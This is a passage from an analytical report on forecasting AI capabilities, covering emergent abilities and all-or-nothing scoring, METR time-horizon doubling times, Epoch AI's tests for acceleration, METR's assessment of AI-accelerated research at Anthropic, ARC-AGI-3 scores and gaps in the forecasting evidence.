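Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete, because it doesn't explain why performance on the intermediate steps rises above chance. They also pointed out that emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct.

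Their point about classification is weaker than it looks, because multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. A model might give the right option a probability of 24% and the top wrong option 26%, so it chooses the wrong one and scores zero. If a slightly larger model swaps those two probabilities, it gets full marks. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the overall score jumps even though the probabilities have barely changed.

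Wei and colleagues found some evidence of such hidden progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, the larger of the small models gave the correct answers higher probability, though their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers couldn't use these probabilities to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

### What the scoring objection leaves standing

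Users often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Someone who needs ten correct steps can use a model that gets all ten right 90% of the time but not one that does so 0.1% of the time, even if accuracy on each step improved smoothly between the two models. The same is true of a person trying to misuse a model for something that takes ten steps.

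If the scoring explanation is right, though, such a jump is easier to predict. A forecaster can measure the accuracy of each step in smaller models, extrapolate it to larger ones, and calculate the chance of a complete answer. The extrapolation has to be precise. On a ten-step task, a forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per step will predict a score of 35%, but if the model reaches 95% per step, it will score 60%. The steps may also not be independent. A model that can correct its own mistakes will score higher than this calculation would give.

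Small improvements matter even more on longer tasks. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is

n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

This gives 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and 693 steps at 99.9%. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long. If developers keep cutting the error rate by the same proportion each year, the length of tasks models can handle grows exponentially. This is one possible reason METR's time horizons fit an exponential curve, although real tasks rarely divide into equal, independent steps.

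The reply didn't settle the argument. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that other studies still found sharp jumps when they used continuous measures. Kendiukhov thinks training loss is a better guide to emergence than model size. On this view, a model stays at chance on a hard task until its loss has fallen far enough, whether the developer lowered it with more parameters or more data. That would help explain why Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but similar training computation, also scored well above chance on MMLU. But a forecaster still wouldn't know how low the loss must fall before a model can do a task that no model can do yet.

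### Predicting abilities from smaller models

OpenAI made a well-known prediction of this kind for GPT-4, described in its 2023 technical report on the model. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how well GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI extrapolated the average of −ln(P), where P is the chance of solving a problem. If a solution takes n independent steps, then

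−ln P = n × (−ln p)

so this quantity changes as smoothly as the accuracy of a single step. The logarithm removes the jump that all-or-nothing scoring creates.

The method needs success rates above zero, because zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in many attempts. It could not make this kind of prediction for problems that smaller models never solved. The report also gives an example of a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether models judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time, but GPT-4 did very well.

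Researchers have since tried to detect weaker signs of an ability. A test with 100 questions and one attempt at each will usually show 0% for a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. In a 2024 paper on predicting emergent abilities, Hu and colleagues measured very low success rates by having small models attempt each problem until they succeeded. They used these rates to closely predict the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it.

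Snell, Klein and Zhong, also in 2024, fine-tuned small models on a given task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases they could then predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful to a developer planning the next model, but a fourfold increase is much smaller than the 13-fold increase between the two largest models in the GPT-3 paper.

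All these methods require someone to choose the ability first, because forecasters can't extrapolate scores on a test that nobody has thought to run. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people may not discover what a model can do until they try the right prompt. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, seemed to have one purpose, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

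Forecasts based on training computation also miss improvements made after initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from post-training techniques, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computation when it answers, as reasoning models do. Two models with the same loss after initial training can therefore develop quite different abilities.

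### Forecasting during a training run

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is being trained. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier parts of a text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as it formed components called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will come next. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, the induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

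An induction head depends on a simpler component that keeps track of the previous token and usually forms first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this component as an early warning of induction in 30 small two-layer models. The models were trained on an artificial language and were identical except for their random starting points. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, and models whose early component formed sooner nearly always acquired induction sooner (the rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match).

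The early component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the change was practically under way. Howe used half of the models to set a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, which contained the results for all 15 of the others. The results spanned 1,750 steps, so this was much better than giving every model the same forecast.

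Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without changing it. It was right for all ten models of a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. When changes to the training settings more than doubled the delay between the warning and induction, Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning. The new rule was right for all five models in a further test.

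A warning is only useful if it doesn't also go off for models that never develop the ability. Howe tested this with models that could not learn induction, either because they had a single layer or because their training text contained no repetition. At first there were no false alarms. But in a new language where the early component was useful for a different purpose, it formed in all ten models that could not learn induction and set off a false alarm in each. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour.

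Induction is a simple ability with a precursor that researchers already understood, and Howe ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. For most abilities that matter for safety, nobody knows of a comparable precursor. A company also usually trains a leading model only once, so it has no set of similar runs to calibrate the warning against, and no runs in which the ability failed to appear.

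## Changes in the rate of progress since 2024

Progress in language models sped up in 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. By late 2026, researchers were debating whether progress had sped up again.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

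In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale; an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

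| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | a + bt for each group | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Bent line | a + bt, with at most one break | Changes once, if the data favour a break |
| Line with logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, since p is above 1 |
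| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, while an exponential curve means each doubling takes less time than the last.

A curve with more constants can usually fit past data more closely without being any better at prediction, so Epoch AI judged each curve on later data. For its own index, it fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured their errors in predicting later results. It then repeated this through the rest of the data, adding one result to the fit each time. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

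Epoch AI also repeated the test with different selections of models, such as only those that set a record or only numbered releases from three large companies. One version drew straight lines between successive records, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

On the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. AI Impacts had found the same combination of a jump and a faster trend in many older technologies.

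On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, so there was no sign of a speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks. Computers can check the answers to such tasks, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

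The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the speedup. Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a separate line for them.

The test is also little help in predicting what will happen next, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The two lines imply that progress sped up once and has been steady since, whereas those curves imply that it is still speeding up.

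### A forecast from September 2024

To see what the trend implied just before the change, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since different models take overlapping sets of tests, researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. This method underlies Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

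Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend up to the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose this date as the worst case for extrapolation. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Because the forecast only extended the existing trend, the miss was entirely a departure from that trend and involved no forecaster error.

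They also let a computer search for the point where the slope changed. It chose April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, or 1.95 times as fast. They found that capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, using

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

With this conversion, the horizon doubled about every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it.

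A modest error in forecasting the capability score can therefore mean a large error in forecasting task length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, scored 1.81. A forecaster who used only the slower slope would have expected a score of about 2.2 by August 2025, which corresponds to tasks of about 36 minutes. GPT-5 scored 2.65 that month, and METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

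The search for a break is not very reliable on its own. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A positive result would therefore raise a 50% prior probability of an acceleration to at most 72%. The result from real data is also just below the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. The case for a change in 2024 is strong mainly because Epoch AI's test and METR's time horizons both indicate one.

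April is also several months before the first reasoning model, which could mean that something else started the speed-up. However, a fitted line that can bend but not jump may put the change too early. Suppose a score rises by 1 point a month, jumps by 5 points in month 10, and then rises by 2 points a month. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in month 5. A line with a single bend would fit the data well if it bent around month 5, five months before anything changed.

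### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first estimate, in a March 2025 paper, was that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Ho and colleagues note that the same paper identified a possible shortening to four months during 2024. METR later extended its set of tasks because most of the original ones took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. In November 2026, Faisal put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

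If the doubling time is d months, the horizon after m months has grown by a factor of

2^(m/d)

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is 3.6 will be too low by a factor of 3 after one year, 9 after two and 29 after three. Assuming 4 months instead of 3.6 makes little difference to a one-year forecast, but it makes a three-year forecast too low by a factor of 2.

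Measured in time, the same error is nearly three years. The horizon grows a thousandfold in three years if it doubles every 3.6 months, but in nearly six years if it doubles every seven months.

If the doubling time of 3.6 months is off by up to 10%, the margin in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, yearly growth could be from 8-fold to 13-fold. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

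Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so part of the 2024 speed-up may come from the scale used to measure progress. This cannot explain the more recent growth, because GPT-5 already had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. The horizon then doubled about every 3.8 months, reaching roughly 40 hours in November 2026.

The trend may have sped up again since then, but this is less clear. The best horizon grew eightfold, from about five hours in late November 2025 to roughly 40 hours a year later, which is one doubling every four months. That is only slightly faster than the doubling time of 135 days, or 4.4 months, that Greenblatt calculated for 2025, though both horizons are too uncertain to rule out a larger change.

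### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the 2024 speed-up, so this would be a second doubling of the rate.

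*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

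The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Catching up with other developers could also raise Anthropic's figure. If the industry's best models gain 10 points in a year, a company that starts 5 points behind and catches up gains 15. It progresses 1.5 times as fast as the industry, even though the industry hasn't sped up.

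A twofold speed-up is also hard to see in the time horizons. If the horizon had doubled every 2.2 months since late 2025, twice as fast as during that year, it would have grown from five hours to about 220 hours by November 2026. The reported figure is about 40 hours. These measurements don't directly contradict METR's estimate, because METR included unreleased models and the time horizons cover public models from several companies. But they suggest that most of any further speed-up had not yet reached public models.

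METR's estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate afterwards, could fit the public models alone, but he thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. dprkay's explanation, which combines a jump with a steeper slope, still includes a substantial acceleration.

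Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

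### How much of the speed-up AI caused

The cause of the speed-up matters because some causes can't last. In spring 2026, Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos were chance, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large increase in training computation that it couldn't keep repeating. METR is now confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

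If AI is the main cause, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability grows through better software and through more training computation, so we can write its growth rate as s + c, with s for software and c for computation. If the total doubles while c stays the same, the new rate of software progress is

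s′ = 2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

Software progress must now be three times as fast if software and computation contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

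A tenfold gain is far above what outside observers believed a few months earlier. In spring, Anthropic researchers estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Greenblatt estimated about 1.6 times. Todd also doubted the researchers' estimate, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Either the gain has grown several-fold since spring, or the spring estimates were too low, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

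METR's lower figure of 1.3 would make the numbers easier to reconcile. If software and computation had contributed equally, software progress would be 1.6 times as fast, which would require about 2.6 times as much labour. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

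Cotra's larger concern is that the acceleration could compound, with faster progress producing better AI that speeds up research still more. Suppose progress doubles in speed after 12 months, again after another 6, then after 3, and so on. The intervals add up to 24 months, at which point the speed would become infinite. In practice, something would run short before then, such as computers for experiments. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

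### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

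A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two statements could both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without AI's help, and that help could be just enough to keep the index rising at its old rate. The faster release schedule that Kavukcuoglu described isn't evidence of acceleration either, because a company can release models more often but improve each one less. The steady index is therefore better evidence about the rate, though it covers the company only up to October.

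Google's report and METR's estimate also cover different companies, so Anthropic could be speeding up while Google DeepMind is not. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with that.

### Horizons in real laboratory work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

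He estimates that the best models available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that AI could reliably (80% of the time) do real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's benchmark figure may be too high because he converts Capabilities Index scores into time horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly. If the newest models have the same ratio between the two horizons as GPT-5, their 80% horizon is only about seven hours, which is about a quarter of Naam's figure but still roughly 35 times OpenAI's.

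Real work also includes tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as unclear instructions or missing files. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, a model must succeed at about 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's logistic curve and a steepness of 1, the tasks would have to be a quarter as long as they could be without these failures. This could explain only part of the 35-fold gap.

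A constant gap would not affect the rate of progress. If real horizons were always 33 times shorter but doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will become steadily less accurate. But the data cover only four months at one company, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

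Other tests support the idea that progress is uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the Capabilities Index, met the standard expected of an employee. These results measure ability at one time, so they can't show how fast it is rising.

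### How unexpected the acceleration was

METR's estimate surprised even people who had expected fast progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected". They interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

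According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by METR's result. He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But the AI Futures Project had made its forecasts by then, so it could not have used that figure.

Whether these forecasts were far off depends on where the true figure falls within METR's wide range. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the change, the speed-up from AI is about 1.23. That would be within the range Greenblatt expected and would not count against the AI Futures Project's forecast.

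The group has nevertheless changed its predictions substantially. Its members now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date, because the speed-up grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the others. Requiring a smaller speed-up in November would probably make the date later still. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that METR itself considers very uncertain.

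## How tests, thresholds and secrecy produce surprises

METR's estimate is uncertain partly because benchmarks give a distorted picture of progress. A test can make steady improvement look like a leap, or be too easy to show a real one. Outsiders also see only the models that companies release.

### Why steady progress can look abrupt

Percentage scores usually follow an S-shaped curve because they can't go below 0 or above 100. The formula that Ho and colleagues used to compare benchmarks has a simple version:

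score = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 4 and a developer releases five models, each 2 units more able than the last.

| Ability | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 2 | 12% | 10 |
| 4 | 50% | 38 |
| 6 | 88% | 38 |
| 8 | 98% | 10 |

A forecaster who saw the first two scores and expected another 10-point gain would predict 22% for the third model. It would score 50%. The whole 28-point miss is forecaster error, because ability kept rising at the same rate and the forecaster extended the trend on the wrong scale. The right scale is

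ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

This conversion works badly for very low scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats any score below 5% on its visual puzzles as probable noise. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on them in May 2025, and a puzzle-solving program from 2020 scored 1.6%. On the previous version of the test, they had scored 53% and 17%. The new version was so hard that it hid most of the difference between them.

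A noisy score near zero can also distort an extrapolation. On the converted scale, 1% and 3% are 1.1 units apart, more than half a step in the table above. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, since few models have scored well on them yet. Forecasters who relied on those estimates would expect the benchmarks to last longer than they do.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

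The ARC-AGI tests are designed so that AI models score near zero at first. Their makers want puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the third version, an AI agent plays small turn-based games on a coloured grid without being told the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1% in March 2026.

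| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

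The scoring rule exaggerates the rise. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed, and squares the result. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a human gets 1%. If it halved its actions three times, its score would rise to 4%, then 16%, then 64%, which is roughly the rise between March and September. This can't be the full explanation, because many agents in March probably failed to finish levels at all.

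A model's score also depends on how the test is set up. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled OpenAI, since the model had already solved an old problem in mathematics. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of preserving the model's reasoning between turns and condensing long histories. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

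*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits Astra's near-perfect score to the setup (the "harness"). The setup does explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, since the same model produced both scores, but the model improved too. Sol's score could triple only if it started at 33% or less, well below the 62.7% Astra scored without the adapted setup.

Astra's results also show how a test loses information near its maximum score. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, a difference of one unit on the converted scale. In the adapted setup, the two scores were 98.4% and 98.6%. A full unit of extra ability would have raised the score only from 98.4% to 99.4%, so extra effort might have helped just as much without anyone being able to tell. A score of 100% doesn't convert to a finite ability.

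This year's progress looks uneven even after allowing for the S-curve. If the standard setup stayed the same, the score rose by at least 5.1 units between March and September, but by only 0.3 between September and November. Astra may have been a real jump in the ability that the games test. Alternatively, models may have been improving for months at levels too low to register, or companies may have trained their models on similar games.

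ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the first two versions. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code while solving a puzzle, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC Prize responded by making ARC-AGI-3's private games less like the public ones. The ARC-AGI-3 scores alone can't show whether the underlying ability jumped. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the same models' results on other tests of similar abilities that were neither too hard nor too easy for them.

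A sudden rise in scores can still reflect a real change. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that scores on the first ARC test stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. They then rose quickly when researchers let models adapt or reason at length while solving each puzzle. ARC Prize reports that language models without these methods still do poorly on the test, so making models larger would probably not have produced the same rise. A forecaster who attributed the whole jump to the S-curve would have missed a new way of using AI.

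### When a test is too easy to show a jump

METR measures time horizons, which have no maximum, using tasks of limited length. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 5.3 to 66 hours. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was.

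The main problem is that METR had few long tasks, with only 19 above eight hours. If a model can do half of all tasks of a given length, its measured success rate on 19 of them could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72% by chance alone. In METR's logistic formula with a steepness of 1, the horizon is the task length multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.6. METR also uses shorter tasks to fit the curve, but if a model solves nearly all of them, those results provide little information about where its success rate falls to half.

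The two intervals overlap so much that both models could have had a horizon of ten hours, with no progress between them. The true figures could also have been 3 and 50 hours, a difference of more than two years of progress at the long-run doubling time of 210 days. METR can compare the models more precisely than the intervals suggest, because it tests them on the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. Even so, a forecaster could not have ruled out either a small improvement or a large one.

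The choice of statistical method adds some uncertainty. In a March reanalysis, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the method lowered recent 50% horizons and often raised 80% horizons. The results generally stayed within the published intervals, but mainly because those intervals were wide.

Longer tasks would help, and METR added some in November, but they are expensive and soon become too easy. Timing three experts on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a set of tasks up to four times as long as the best model's horizon will be out of date in about seven months.

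Gaps in the record can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. METR has limited staff and does not measure every model, and by May it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If three successive models had time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours and METR skipped the second, the published record would show one fourfold increase instead of two doublings.

### An audit of the forecasting evidence

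Problems like these affect most of the data behind AI forecasts. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from trends in training computation but found that the public evidence was insufficient. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with public weights had a computation estimate, but METR had measured none of them. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no computation estimate, including all those from 2026. So when a new closed model jumps ahead, forecasters usually can't check whether its developer simply used far more computation.

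The evidence also comes from few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Costa measures this concentration by summing the squares of the sources' shares, which gives 0.542, the same as if about 1.85 equally large sources had supplied everything. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, most of the evidence will share the same error.

The 73% figure probably overstates METR's share, because the 52 results seem to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems. Counting each system once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%. Costa also chose the systems for a particular analysis and describes them as a sample, so another selection could give quite different percentages. The lack of overlap between computation data and horizon data is harder to attribute to Costa's selection, because it follows from what companies disclose and which models METR tests.

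Costa's third problem arises when researchers replace a benchmark with a new version. Seven systems had horizons on both METR's original tasks and the larger set it introduced in early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones. Each doubling on the old version was therefore a 2.3-fold increase on the new one:

2^1.206 ≈ 2.3

If that ratio held throughout, a doubling time of 210 days on the old tasks would be 174 days on the new ones for the same models. METR keeps the two versions in separate series, so its own trend lines don't mix them. But a forecaster who predicted a horizon under the old version and checked it against the new one could mistake the change of tasks for faster progress. The ratio is a rough estimate from only seven systems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice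 as large.

Whether a new version of a test seems to keep the old scale can also depend on how one measures the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with more answer options. Scores rose at almost the same rate on both exams on the converted scale used earlier in this section (a ratio of 0.98), but the ratio was 1.31 in percentage points. Detecting a 10% difference reliably would take about 23 systems for MMLU and 31 for METR's horizons, far more than researchers have tested on both versions.

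### Mathematical problems as yes-or-no milestones

A famous conjecture is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because it stays open until someone settles it. Several were settled in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n.

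By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI. The conjecture says that any network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

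These dates show when AI crossed each threshold but not how quickly it approached them. A model with a 1% chance of settling a conjecture will usually leave the same public record as a model with no chance. A problem's age is also a poor measure of its difficulty, because generations of specialists have failed to solve some old problems while others have had little attention. Researchers therefore have no earlier yearly rate of progress from which to calculate the size of a jump, whereas AI Impacts had one for ships and explosives.

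The number of attempts also affects how impressive a result is. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

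At the same success rate, a company that tried 100 problems would have had about nine results to announce. A large rise in solved problems from one year to the next could come from better models, more attempts, or both. To tell which, a forecaster needs to know how many problems were tried and, ideally, how an older model did on the same list.

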